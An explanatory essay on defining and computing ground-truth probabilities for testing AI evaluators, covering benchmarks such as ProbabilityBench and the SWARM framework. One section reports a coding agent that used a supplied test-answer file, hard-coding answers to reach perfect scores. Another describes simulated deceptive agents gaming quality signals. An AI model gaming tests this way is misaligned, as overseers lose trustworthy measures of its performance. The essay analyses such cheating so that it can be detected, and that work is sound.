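The ranking is the same in all three columns because moving from one to the next adds the same amount to every row. But the sizes of the errors change. The constant evaluator's error is 28 times the slightly-off evaluator's when measured against p, and only 1.4 times when measured against f. A tester can use either standard to find out which evaluator is better, but can't tell from the error against f whether an evaluator is good enough.

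Even ranking the evaluators takes more cases with full-state probabilities than with ground-truth probabilities. The mix of agent types in the sample varies by chance, which makes the comparison noisy, though less noisy than with outcomes. Telling the constant evaluator from the perfect one took 490 cases with outcomes. By the same calculation, it takes about 110 with full-state probabilities, compared with two with ground-truth probabilities.

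The ranking also depends on using squared error. Under mean *absolute* error against f, the order reverses: the evaluator that guesses the type scores 0.095 and the perfect one 0.151. This happens because the best report under absolute error is the median of f rather than its mean, and the median is 0.40 for agents that show the sign, since 72% of them have f = 0.40. Log loss doesn't have this problem. The perfect evaluator's expected log loss is 0.526, of which 0.097 comes from hidden information and 0.429 from luck. The 0.097 is the same for every evaluator that sees only the transcript.

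Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also split the evaluator's own error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the gap between a report and the success rate among all cases that receive that report. The *grouping* term measures the error from giving the same report to cases whose evidence points to different probabilities. The type-guesser's 0.0097 is all miscalibration, and a tester could remove it by converting every 0.40 into 0.54 and every 0.90 into 0.82. The constant evaluator's 0.0147 is all grouping error, which no conversion can remove because its reports don't depend on the sign.

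### Why visible evidence is the better standard

An evaluator that sees only the transcript can't distinguish an unreliable agent from a reliable one when their transcripts are identical. If it reports 0.40 for the unreliable agent with the sign, it must also report 0.40 for the reliable agent, whose full-state probability is 0.90. The full-state standard is therefore impossible to meet, and applying it to single cases can favor the wrong answer. When the sign is present, a report of 0.40 scores better than the correct 0.54 in 72% of cases.

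The person who uses the report usually has only the transcript too. When deciding whether to hand the task to a human, they should expect 54 successes in 100 such cases. Knowing that each agent's true probability of success was either 0.40 or 0.90 wouldn't change that decision unless they could tell which agent they had.

Full-state probabilities are still useful for judging the whole monitoring arrangement. Suppose a guardrail sees a command that runs a script, but not the script itself. If such commands are almost always harmless, 0.02 may be the right probability of harm given the command alone, even when this particular script is nearly certain to cause harm. The guardrail makes no error by answering 0.02, though the people who decided what to show it may have made one. In the hand-off world, replacing the constant evaluator with one that reads transcripts perfectly reduces the expected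 Brier score by 0.0147. Revealing the agent's type would then reduce it by another 0.0378, a larger improvement that a team would miss if it measured only the evaluator's own error.

The 0.1728 is thus irreducible only for an evaluator limited to the transcript. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that irreducible uncertainty depends on what the predictor can observe. Dai and colleagues control the two sources of this uncertainty separately in their worlds of peer review and credit risk. They can hide attributes that affect the outcome, or they can increase the spread of a random adjustment that no version of the memo reveals. A world with hidden attributes can then be as hard to predict as one with noisier outcomes, but more evidence would help only in the first.

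Testers can also confuse the two probabilities when estimating them by reruns. Reruns from one saved state estimate f, while p is the average of f over all the states that fit the evidence, weighted by how likely each state is.

### Evidence the evaluator could have gathered

When the evaluator receives a fixed memo or transcript, the tester can easily specify the visible evidence. But many evaluators of agents can look for more evidence themselves. Those that Kaddour and colleagues tested could read files, search the code and inspect its version history before giving a probability, though they couldn't run tests. For evaluators like these, the tester has to decide whether the ground truth depends on what the evaluator read or on what it could have read.

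The choice of ground truth can change whether an evaluator is judged accurate. Suppose an evaluator in the hand-off world may open the transcript but never does, and always reports 0.75. That report is exactly right given what the evaluator read, which is nothing, but its mean squared error is 0.0147 when judged against what the evaluator could have read. The first standard would give a perfect score to an evaluator that never investigates, so the second seems better for judging the evaluator as a whole. A tester can still use the first to find out whether a bad report came from poor investigation or from poor reasoning about what the investigation found. If investigating takes time or money, stopping early may be reasonable, and the tester should then account for the time or money separately.

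The evaluator's information also includes what it knows about the rules. If it has to learn them from examples, it may not be able to reach the ground-truth probability. Among 25 sample runs of the hand-off world, about six would show the sign. After six examples, an ideal learner that began by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 after a sign as equally likely would still typically miss 0.54 by about 0.15. So if the tester doesn't state the rules, the evaluator's distance from p includes error caused by having few examples, as well as any caused by flawed reasoning. Comparing the evaluator with an ideal learner given the same examples would separate these two sources of error. But the tester would have to choose the learner's initial beliefs, and that choice is hard to defend for worlds much larger than this one.

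### The moment of asking

The ground truth changes as a run proceeds. In the hand-off world, the probability of success is 0.75 before anyone reads the transcript, 0.54 or 0.82 afterwards, and 0 or 1 once the outcome is part of the evidence. A tester therefore has to record when the evaluator was asked and make sure it couldn't see anything from later in the run. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built on the strategy game Freeciv, gives forecasters a report of the game at turn 60 and hides all later turns. The simulator generates those turns before it scores the forecasts, but this doesn't change the ground truth, because a forecaster who can't see a turn is equally uncertain whether or not the computer has already played it.

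Kaddour and colleagues define their target in this way, as the probability that the agent succeeds given the information available when the evaluator is asked. During a run, they asked after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. The right answer for an individual run can rise or fall between these moments, but over all runs its average can't change, because it always equals the overall success rate. In the hand-off world, for example,

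0.25 × 0.54 + 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.135 + 0.615 = 0.75.

This gives a test that needs no simulator. The averages that Kaddour and colleagues report during the run clearly fail it.

| Model | Average estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

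Claude's average estimate of the probability of success fell from 58% early on to 17% later, but the same 100 tasks can't have had both average success probabilities. The estimates fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than in those that failed (by 0.38), so the drop was not a sign that Claude was noticing problems as they appeared.

The timing of a question can also be evidence. Suppose that half of all failed runs in the hand-off world stop before the halfway point, and the tester asks only about runs still in progress at that point. Of every 1,000 runs, 750 succeed, 125 fail before halfway and 125 fail later. Knowing that a run is still in progress is alone enough to raise the probability of success from 0.75 to 750/875, or about 0.86. Asking after a fixed fraction of the steps creates a similar problem. The total number of steps is known only when the run ends, so an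 evaluator that learns a run is halfway through after 40 steps also learns that it will stop at 80. If long runs tend to fail, the ground truth has to account for the run's length.

### What does "interaction quality" mean?

Task success is a convenient event because someone can usually write a test for it. The quality of an interaction between agents, or between an agent and a person, is harder to use because it has no ground-truth probability until the tester picks a specific event. "This interaction is 70% good" could mean that 70% of its goals were met, that seven people in ten would approve of it, or that it had a 70% chance of doing more good than harm.

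If the simulator records a payoff for each interaction, the tester can define the event as a payoff above some threshold. This is unambiguous and easy to compute, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. Suppose an interaction gains 2 with probability 0.5, gains 0.5 with probability 0.3 and loses 4 with probability 0.2. The probability of any gain is 0.8, the probability of gaining more than 1 is 0.5, and the average payoff is 0.35. If the loss were 40 instead of 4, the average would fall to −6.85, but neither probability would change. A tester who cares about rare disasters therefore needs a separate event for them, such as a loss of more than 10. The tester must also specify whose payoff counts, since two agents can both gain from a deal that harms a third.

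When the evaluator estimates approval by raters, the event is that a rater drawn at random from a stated population approves. If 60% of the population would approve, the probability is 0.6. A slightly different event can have a very different probability. With the same population, at least two of three random raters approve with probability 0.648, and most of the population approves with probability 1. Outside a simulator, the share has to be estimated. With 50 raters and 60% approval, its standard error is about seven percentage points, and Dai and colleagues note that such reference probabilities can also depend on how the annotation was organized. In a simulator, the designer can set the share exactly but then has to justify it as a description of real raters.

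Often a language model does the rating. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplace conversations among three to five agents, each with private facts that it may share only with certain colleagues. A judge model reads the whole conversation, along with a list of what every agent knew and was allowed to say. It assesses whether the agents shared what they should, asked the right colleagues, kept secrets and did so quickly. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four measures, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.62. That score is a reasonable summary of performance, but it isn't the probability of any event, so an evaluator's prediction of 0.62 couldn't be right or wrong as a probability. Events that do have a probability include "a fresh run of this scenario will contain a critical privacy violation" and "the judge will give this run a score above 0.5".

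The choice between these two events also determines whether the judge's mistakes affect the ground truth. Two of the researchers checked 30 transcripts and found that the judge was right on 94.7% of individual decisions. Suppose that a judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of the other cases. If the true probability of a violation is 0.05, the judge will report one with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The ground truth is therefore 0.05 if the event is a violation and 0.095 if the event is the judge reporting one.

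The benefit of an interaction compared with no interaction is perhaps closest to what people mean by a good interaction, but it is the hardest to turn into an event. The tester runs the simulation with and without the interaction and compares the results. If the task succeeds with probability 0.6 with the interaction and 0.5 without it, the mean benefit is 0.1. The probability that the interaction *helped*, meaning that the task succeeds with it and fails without it, also depends on how the random draws in one run relate to those in the other.

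If the two runs use independent seeds, the probability that the interaction helped is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose instead that the runs share one random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and that the task succeeds if u is below 0.6 with the interaction and below 0.5 without it. The interaction then helps only when u lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1.

| Result | Independent seeds | Fully shared randomness |
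|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds only with the interaction (it helped) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Succeeds only without it (it hurt) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fails either way | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean benefit (helped minus hurt) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An evaluator that reports a 0.3 chance that the interaction helped is exactly right under one design and wrong by a factor of three under the other, even though the agents are identical in both.

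*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for comparisons between two language models. If the models give the preferred answer with probabilities a and b, where a is larger, the better model wins with probability a(1 − b) under independent randomness and a − b under shared randomness. The second formula assumes counterfactual stability. Roughly, this means that if a model draws an answer using certain random numbers, the same numbers must still produce that answer when its probability rises relative to the alternatives.

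With more than two models, even the ranking can change. In their example, three models answer two prompts and give the preferred answer with these probabilities.

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 ranks last under independent randomness and first under shared randomness. A tester who ranked three kinds of interaction by their chance of helping could get the same reversal. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that rankings differed in practice, using 500 questions from users of a chatbot site. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first under independent randomness, but the original model ranked first alone under shared randomness.

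Shared randomness has the advantage of comparing two worlds that are alike except for the interaction, which is a natural reading of "it helped". However, it makes the answer depend on how the programmer turned random numbers into events. Suppose that the task without the interaction succeeds when u is *above* 0.5 instead of below it. Its success rate is still 0.5, but the interaction now helps whenever u is below 0.5, so the probability that it helped is 0.5. Counterfactual stability rules out this contrived version, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues themselves say that the condition must be justified by domain knowledge.

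Sharing the randomness is also difficult in a simulation with many steps. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain why for models of epidemics. Most such models take all their random numbers from a single stream. If a vaccinated person needs one draw fewer than an unvaccinated one, every later draw can be used for a different decision, and the two runs diverge even though they started from the same seed. A harmless and effective vaccine will then seem to increase disease in too many pairs of runs. Klein and colleagues solved this by giving each type of decision its own stream, resetting the streams to a known position at every time step, and assigning each person a fixed place in the list of draws. In a simulator without such precautions, a "shared seed" gives an unknown mixture of shared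 and independent randomness, and the probability that the interaction helped will depend on details of the code.

*CivWorldBench* deals with the same difficulty by running several branches from each saved game. One branch contains a real change, such as a larger treasury, another contains a placebo change that should have almost no effect, and two more have no change. Reloading or editing a game can alter the sequence of random numbers, so even the unchanged branches may differ. The placebo and unchanged branches give a rough idea of how much difference to expect from this alone.

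For most purposes, the tester can avoid the problem by asking the evaluator for two probabilities, success with the interaction and success without it. Each has its own ground truth, regardless of how the seeds are set, and their difference is enough to decide whether to interact. If a human would finish the hand-off task with probability 0.7, handing it over raises the probability of success by 0.16 when the sign is present and lowers it by 0.12 when the sign is absent. How often the human would have succeeded in the runs where the agent failed doesn't affect that decision. The chance of having helped or hurt does matter to an auditor who wants to know whether an interaction *caused* a particular failure. The tester should then state how the two runs share their randomness, because that is part of the event's definition.

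### A label without an event behind it

SWARM, a framework for simulating populations of interacting agents, shows how easily a quality score can be mistaken for a probability. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) use it in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* to study rules such as taxes and audits. They assume that each interaction has a hidden true value, beneficial or harmful, and give it a label p, meant to be the probability that it is beneficial. They compute p from four signals, each scaled between −1 and 1.

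| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress on the task | 0.4 |
| Amount of rework needed | 0.2 |
| Rejections by a verifier and misuse of tools | 0.2 |
| Change in the other agent's engagement | 0.2 |

The rework and rejection signals are highest when there are no problems. The weighted sum v therefore also lies between −1 and 1, and a logistic function converts it into the label:

p = sigmoid(2v) = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)).

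For example, take an interaction that completes its task (+1), needs one round of rework (−0.4), has no rejections or misuse (+1) and leaves engagement unchanged (0). Its weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.08 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.52, and its label is 0.74.

The formula only produces probability labels from 0.119 (at v = −1) to 0.881 (at v = 1). Aiersilan and Savitt measure the *toxicity* of a population as the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions, so measured toxicity can't fall below 0.119, even if every interaction is perfect and every signal shows it. Their appendix gives adversarial agents average labels below the formula's minimum, 0.098 with the usual weights and 0.034 with more weight on task progress, so either these figures come from a different mapping or they contain an error.

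The factor of 2 matters as much as the signals. Baseline toxicity in the main experiments is 0.300, which would correspond to v = 0.42 if all interactions had the same score. With a factor of 1, the same interactions would have a toxicity of 0.40, and with a factor of 4 it would be 0.16. All three values come from the same behaviour, and choosing between them would require a record of which interactions were harmful.

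Aiersilan and Savitt call the sigmoid "calibrated" when they introduce it, but in their limitations they describe it as uncalibrated and a "stark simplification". They write that real use would require calibration against extensive human labels. They also report that changing the weights on the signals doesn't change which interactions rank higher overall. The label can therefore be used to compare rules within the simulator, but some of their conclusions depend on its absolute level.

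One such conclusion is that total welfare falls from +262 to −67 when agents have to pay for all the harm they cause. In the payoff settings with a harm level of 2, the expected surplus of an interaction is 2p − (1 − p), and each of the two agents pays 2(1 − p) for harm. Leaving aside taxes and reputation, the total is

2p − (1 − p) − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 5,

which is negative if p is below 0.714. The average label in that experiment was 0.685. If the labels were too low by just 0.03, welfare would come out slightly positive, and the claim that full payment makes the population unsustainable would no longer hold.

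The payoffs are expected values calculated from p, and the paper describes no separate draw of the true value. Testing an evaluator against these labels would measure how well it reproduces the formula, which is circular. To give the probability a ground truth, the designer would first draw the true value of each interaction, with a probability that depends on the agents and the task, and then generate noisy signals from it. Bayes' rule would then give the correct probability for any set of signals, as it gives 0.54 for the warning sign.

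The designer could then check the formula. A logistic function of a weighted sum is a sensible form, and it is exactly right if the signals are independent given the true value and each shifts the log-odds in proportion to its size. But the correct formula usually also includes a constant for how common beneficial interactions are. Suppose 80% of interactions are beneficial, and a weighted sum of zero is equally common among beneficial and harmful ones. The correct probability at that sum is 0.8, but the formula without the constant gives 0.5.

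An independent quality variable would also show how easily agents can manipulate the signals. Aiersilan and Savitt include deceptive agents that keep engagement high and rework low but make almost no progress on the task. If such an agent also avoids rejections and misuse flags and gets the highest engagement score, its sum is 0.6 and its label is 0.77. An honest agent with typical task progress of 0.8, a clean record and unchanged engagement has a sum of 0.72 and a label of 0.81. By these labels, the two agents are almost equally beneficial. If the simulator recorded the true value of each interaction, a tester could see how often the deceptive agent's interactions did harm and how far 0.77 was from the true probability.

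## How can a ground-truth probability be computed exactly?

A designer can compute a ground-truth probability exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the full states that fit the visible evidence. This works if there are few enough states to list, or if the world is regular enough that most of the sum cancels. Language models need the evidence as text, but the probability stays the same as long as the text contains exactly the information the designer meant to show. Dai and colleagues built *ProbabilityBench* this way and published its rules in enough detail for readers to check some of the probabilities by hand.

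### Two known distributions

In the simplest case, the evidence is a single number. Suppose a monitoring tool gives each transcript a score x. The designer draws x from a normal distribution with mean 1 for runs that succeed and mean −1 for runs that fail, both with standard deviation 1. If a share π of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

P(success | x) = π f₁(x) / (π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x)),

where f₁ and f₀ are the two densities. For these distributions the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is e^(2x), or about 2.72 at x = 0.5. The probability of success at that score is therefore 0.73 if half of all runs succeed and 0.89 if three quarters do.

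When π = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), the function SWARM uses to turn its signals into labels. The function is an assumption in SWARM, but here it follows from how the designer generated the scores.

Alasalmi and colleagues made their synthetic problem harder by giving the classifiers only features derived from the original coordinates. This leaves the true probability unchanged only if the derived features keep all the relevant information. In the example above, a classifier that saw x² instead of x couldn't tell 0.5 from −0.5. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the right answer would then be 0.50 instead of 0.73. The same problem can arise when a designer turns facts into text.

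### Adding up the hidden states

Dai and colleagues give a recipe for worlds with richer evidence:

1. Choose a finite number of hidden factors, each with finitely many values, and specify the probability of every combination. One combination is a full state z.
2. Write a rule g that determines the outcome from the full state, with no further randomness.
3. Write a second rule φ that determines what the evaluator sees. It drops or merges some of the facts, so many full states produce the same evidence.
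4. For given evidence x, divide the total probability of the states that fit x and have a positive outcome by the total probability of all states that fit x.

As a formula,

The probability that Y = 1 given x, written P(Y = 1 | x), is the sum of P(z) over all states z with φ(z) = x and g(z) = 1, divided by the sum of P(z) over all states z with φ(z) = x.

This recipe puts all the randomness in the first step. The hand-off world fits it if the world's full state also includes the random draws, such as rolls of three ten-sided dice. The agent is reliable if the first die shows 1 to 7. The warning sign appears if the second die shows 1 for a reliable agent, or 1 to 6 for an unreliable one. The task succeeds if the third die shows 1 to 9 for a reliable agent, or 1 to 4 for an unreliable one. The dice have 1,000 equally likely combinations. The sign appears in 250 of them, and the task succeeds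 in 135 of those 250, so the probability of success given the sign is again 0.54.

The peer-review world of *ProbabilityBench* is larger, but the arithmetic is no harder. Each submission has a type (theoretical, empirical or applied) and eight quality factors with levels 0, 1 and 2. The score is a weighted sum of the levels, plus 0.6 for each of two especially good combinations. A hidden adjustment R, which represents disagreement among reviewers, shifts the score by a whole number from −5 to 5 and is 0 with probability 0.72. A submission is accepted if its score plus R is at least 11.5 and it has no serious technical flaw.

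One of the memos in the paper describes a theoretical submission that earns these points.

| Factor | In the memo | Level | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Incremental | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Significance | Narrow | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Technical validity | Sound | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Evidence | 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Comparison with prior work | Partial | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
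| Reproducibility | Partial | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The total is 12.0 and neither bonus applies, so the submission gets in unless R is negative. R is negative with probability 0.14, so the ground-truth probability is 0.86, the figure printed above the memo.

This memo shows all eight factors. Dai and colleagues call this setting Low because little uncertainty remains. In the Medium setting, the memo leaves out novelty, so the designer has to average over its three possible levels.

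| Hidden novelty | Probability | Score | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 0.48 | 12.0 | 0.860 |
| Substantial | 0.27 | 13.7 | 0.980 |
| Major | 0.25 | 15.4 | 0.995 |

The weighted average is 0.926, which is higher than before because this submission has the lowest level of novelty and the evaluator no longer has that information.

The High setting also leaves out technical validity. Half of all submissions are technically sound, but sound submissions are more likely to have strong evidence. Because this submission has strong evidence, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is sound from 0.50 to 0.72 and lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 0.15 to 0.01. The probability of acceptance is then 0.80. Simple averaging with the original shares would ignore the link between soundness and evidence and incorrectly give 0.64.

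The peer-review world has 216,513 states including R, few enough for a computer to list. The credit-risk world has 393,660 states. One of its printed memos leaves out a company's cash buffer and when its debts fall due. Given this memo, the probability of default is 0.123. Nearly all of that (0.109) comes from one of the nine combinations of these hidden values, in which the company has little cash and most of its debt is due soon.

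The same enumeration gives the *Bayes error*, which is the error rate of the best possible yes-or-no guess from the visible evidence.

| World | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Covert transfer | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.145 |
| Credit risk | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.167 |

Doubling the probability that R is nonzero, without hiding any more factors, raises the Low figure for peer review from 0.034 to 0.067.

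### When there are too many states to list

In the covert-transfer world, a worker files reports under names that contain 16 letters. There are about 4 × 10²² possible names, too many to list, but almost everything in the sum cancels.

The tag is equally likely to be any of the 26 letters. With probability one half, the worker hides it by writing it over one letter of the file name: the fifth in progress updates, the ninth in reports of experiment results and the thirteenth in error reports. All the other letters are random. The memo behind the 0.765 concerns an error report named bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt, so the relevant letter is the thirteenth, h. The auditor knows that the tag is one of m letters that include h.

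If the worker hid the tag, the letter at position 13 is the tag, so it is h with probability 1/m. If the worker didn't, the letter is random, and it is h with probability 1/26. The other 15 letters are equally likely in both cases and cancel. Since the worker hides the tag half the time,

P(hidden | evidence) = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m).

| What the auditor knows about the tag | m | Probability that the worker hid it |
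|---|---|---|
| The exact letter | 1 | 26/27 = 0.963 |
| A range of four letters | 4 | 26/30 = 0.867 |
| A range of eight letters | 8 | 26/34 = 0.765 |

If the letter at that position is outside the auditor's range, the probability is 0, because a hidden tag would have put a letter from the range there.

The Bayes error also has a short formula. When the letter is in the range, the probability that the worker hid the tag is above one half, so the best guess is that it did. This guess is wrong only when a random letter falls in the range by chance. In the High setting, the alphabet is split into three ranges of eight letters and one of two, so a chance match has probability (3 × 8² + 2²)/26² = 0.29. The worker leaves the name alone half the time, so the Bayes error is half of that, 0.145.

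### Keeping the probability the same in text

These calculations give the probability of an outcome given facts such as "validity: sound", but a language model reads a memo. Dai and colleagues prove that the probability given the memo is the same as the probability given the facts if the memo preserves all the visible facts and adds no other information about the outcome.

A memo adds nothing if the program that writes it receives only the visible facts. The program may also vary its style, as long as the variation is unrelated to the outcome. Anyone who already has the facts x then learns nothing more about the outcome Y from the text T, so P(Y | T, x) = P(Y | x). A memo loses nothing if a reader can recover every visible fact from it. Knowing the text then includes knowing the facts, so P(Y | T) = P(Y | T, x). Together,

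P(Y | T) = P(Y | T, x) = P(Y | x).

To meet both conditions, Dai and colleagues use a fixed phrase for each value of each factor. No phrase occurs inside another, so a simple search program can turn the memo back into facts. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a manuscript. These are independent of everything else, so they don't change the probability, but the evaluator has to work that out.

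The hand-off world shows why both conditions are necessary. If the program that wrote the transcripts had data on which agents were unreliable and described them in harsher words, an evaluator could make better estimates than 0.54 and 0.82, and the tester would count those estimates as errors. If the program left out the warning sign half the time, transcripts without a sign would include some of the runs that had one. Of 1,000 runs, 875 would then have transcripts without a sign, and 682.5 of those would succeed on average, so the correct answer for such a transcript would be 0.78 instead of 0.82.

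The requirement to lose nothing is slightly stricter than necessary, since a memo could omit irrelevant details without changing the probability. Both conditions concern only what is in the text, so they don't guarantee that an evaluator will understand it. In covert transfer, for example, the memo contains the report type and the file name, but not the rule that connects them.

### How models performed

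Dai and colleagues compared eight generative language models with eight *decision models*. Given a description and a question with a fixed set of answers, a decision model returns a probability for each answer without generating text. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, introduced this interface.

Each model received 25 memos with their outcomes and then judged 300 new ones. Dai and colleagues ran this test with three random samples in each world, all in the Medium setting. They measured how far the reported probability q was from the true probability p by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from reporting q instead of p. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both cost much more than the decision models.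 In fourteen cases, no other model was both cheaper and more accurate, and ten of those cases were decision models. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the differences behind this count are statistically significant. They left Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the covert-transfer comparison because a content filter blocked 16 of its 900 answers.

In a second experiment, they gave Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna 0, 10, 25 or 50 examples and tested them on 500 cases per sample. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. An evaluator that ignored the memo and always reported the acceptance rate of 0.241 would have a divergence equal to the information that the memo carries about the outcome. The acceptance rate alone leaves 0.797 bits of uncertainty per submission and the memo leaves 0.280, a difference of 0.517 bits, or about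 0.36 nats, the unit used for the divergences above. With 50 examples, Luna therefore did worse on average than an evaluator that ignored the memo.

More examples improved both models in credit risk, Jev more than Luna. In covert transfer, they made little difference to Jev, and Luna did best with none. Luna's results also varied a lot between samples, so the 0.411 is a rough figure. The experiment doesn't show why examples made Luna worse in covert transfer. Perhaps Luna treated single outcomes, which are partly luck, as evidence of firm rules.

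### Checking the metrics themselves

A tester who knows the true probabilities can also check whether the usual metrics work. Dai and colleagues did this by testing several of them on problems with known answers.

One metric was multicalibration error, the largest gap between reports and outcomes in any combination of a group and a probability bin, with each gap weighted by the share of cases it covers. In peer review there were 53 groups plus the whole population, and ten bins, which makes up to 540 combinations. An evaluator that reports the true probabilities has an error of zero, but its *estimated* error was positive at every sample size, because the metric is the largest gap and chance alone produces gaps. The estimates shrank as samples grew, and they clearly separated an evaluator that always reported the base rate from a logistic regression. The metric is therefore useful for comparing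 evaluators, but a positive value doesn't prove miscalibration.

Estimates of the Bayes error did worse. The methods tested predict each case's outcome from the most similar cases in the sample, then use the mistakes to put bounds on the Bayes error. With 4,000 cases, the range between those bounds often lay entirely above the true value, especially in the Low setting, where the true value is 0.034 for peer review and 0.026 for credit risk. Even the most similar memo in a sample of that size may differ in something important, and the method then counts errors caused by the poor match as unavoidable uncertainty. Removing the irrelevant details lowered the estimates in the Low setting but didn't fix the problem. A team that relied on such an estimate could conclude that its evaluator had almost no room to improve when it had plenty.

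They also studied what a tester can learn from a few outcomes per case. Suppose every case has probability 0.5 and the tester draws two outcomes for each. The fraction of positive outcomes will be 0 for a quarter of the cases, 0.5 for half and 1 for a quarter, even though the true probability is always 0.5. Observed fractions were similarly misleading in the High setting of credit risk with two outcomes per case. A model fitted to them matched their distribution to within 0.017, but was 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities. Both figures are the average distance the probabilities would have to move for the two distributions to match. More outcomes per case narrowed the gap.

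### Perfect scores from stolen answers

Known probabilities can also reveal that an evaluator has seen the test answers. Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, working as a coding agent, learn from 50 examples and write programs that predict outcomes from memos. They then ran each program on 500 test cases. In half of the 54 trials, the agent also had a file with the test outcomes and instructions to maximize accuracy on those cases.

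Some of the resulting programs were right on all 500 cases, which is better than the Bayes error allows on average. The researchers calculated *expected accuracy*, which gives each guess credit equal to its true probability of being right. No program can beat the best possible guesser on this measure, and the programs with access to the answers scored below that guesser on average.

One program for covert transfer had found the rule about letter positions, but it also contained a list of eleven file names where the letter matched the tag by accident. For these it answered that the worker had not hidden the tag, which was correct all eleven times and raised its realized accuracy to 100%. But given an exact match, the probability that the worker hid the tag is 0.963, so each of these answers received a credit of 0.037 instead of the 0.963 for the opposite answer. Averaged over 500 cases, the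 eleven losses lower the program's expected accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, from the attainable 98.2% to 96.2%.

Deleting the answer file made no difference to this program, because the agent had already copied what it needed. For a credit-risk program that looked up the answers as it ran, deleting the file reduced accuracy from 100% to 83.8%. A tester who checked for cheating only by deleting the file would have missed the first program.

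A program written without access to the answers also inferred the position rule from only 50 memos. Its expected accuracy was 98.1%, the best possible on its test cases, but it reported a probability of 1 for every match instead of 0.963. The instructions specified classification accuracy as the goal, and a program can achieve the best possible accuracy even when its probabilities are wrong.

### Calculating a probability versus learning it

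None of these evaluators knew the rules of the world, but in another kind of test the text states all the probabilities and the evaluator only has to calculate. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) introduces a dataset of such problems called BLInD. Each problem describes two to ten yes-or-no events, and each event depends directly on at most one other. The hand-off world would fit this format. The text would state that the agent is reliable with 70% probability, that the sign appears with 10% probability if the agent is reliable, and so on, and the evaluator would have to calculate the probability of success given the sign. Standard software computes the exact answer.

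Nafar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.01 of the truth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 problems of each size.

| How GPT-4 answered | 2 events | 3 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a number only | 44 | 23 | 2 |
| With its reasoning, then a number | 79 | 63 | 6 |
| With a program in the probabilistic language ProbLog | 99 | 98 | 96 |

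The model could usually set up the problem but not do the arithmetic. Its errors were usually large, and a tolerance of 0.05 would have given almost the same results.

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a full description of an invented world of proteins, including all its probability distributions, and the results of up to six experiments. They asked the models for the probability of each of eight protein classes. Recent open models came close to the exact answers when they used a reasoning mode, but models without one were far off. In a harder version, the probabilities have no closed-form solution and require numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses identified the need for simulation, but without tools they relied on made-up simulation results or crude approximations. When the model could run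 Python code, its answers were close to correct.

A good result on a test like BLInD therefore shows that an evaluator can calculate, which recent models with reasoning and tools usually can, but not whether it knows how much a particular warning sign matters. Real transcripts don't come with these probabilities, so tests in which the evaluator has to learn them are closer to its actual job. A tester could check whether a poor result comes from a lack of examples or from bad reasoning by presenting the same cases twice, once with the rules stated and once with only examples. If an evaluator answers 0.54 with the rules and 0.75 with only examples, it has trouble learning the probabilities rather than doing the arithmetic.

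*BayesBench* (Jiang, Efroni and Samanta, 2026) compares a model's beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer in simulated environments, where the model has to infer a hidden quantity as evidence arrives over several turns of a conversation. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones generally did better, but their updates matched the exact answer only occasionally.

### What exactness costs

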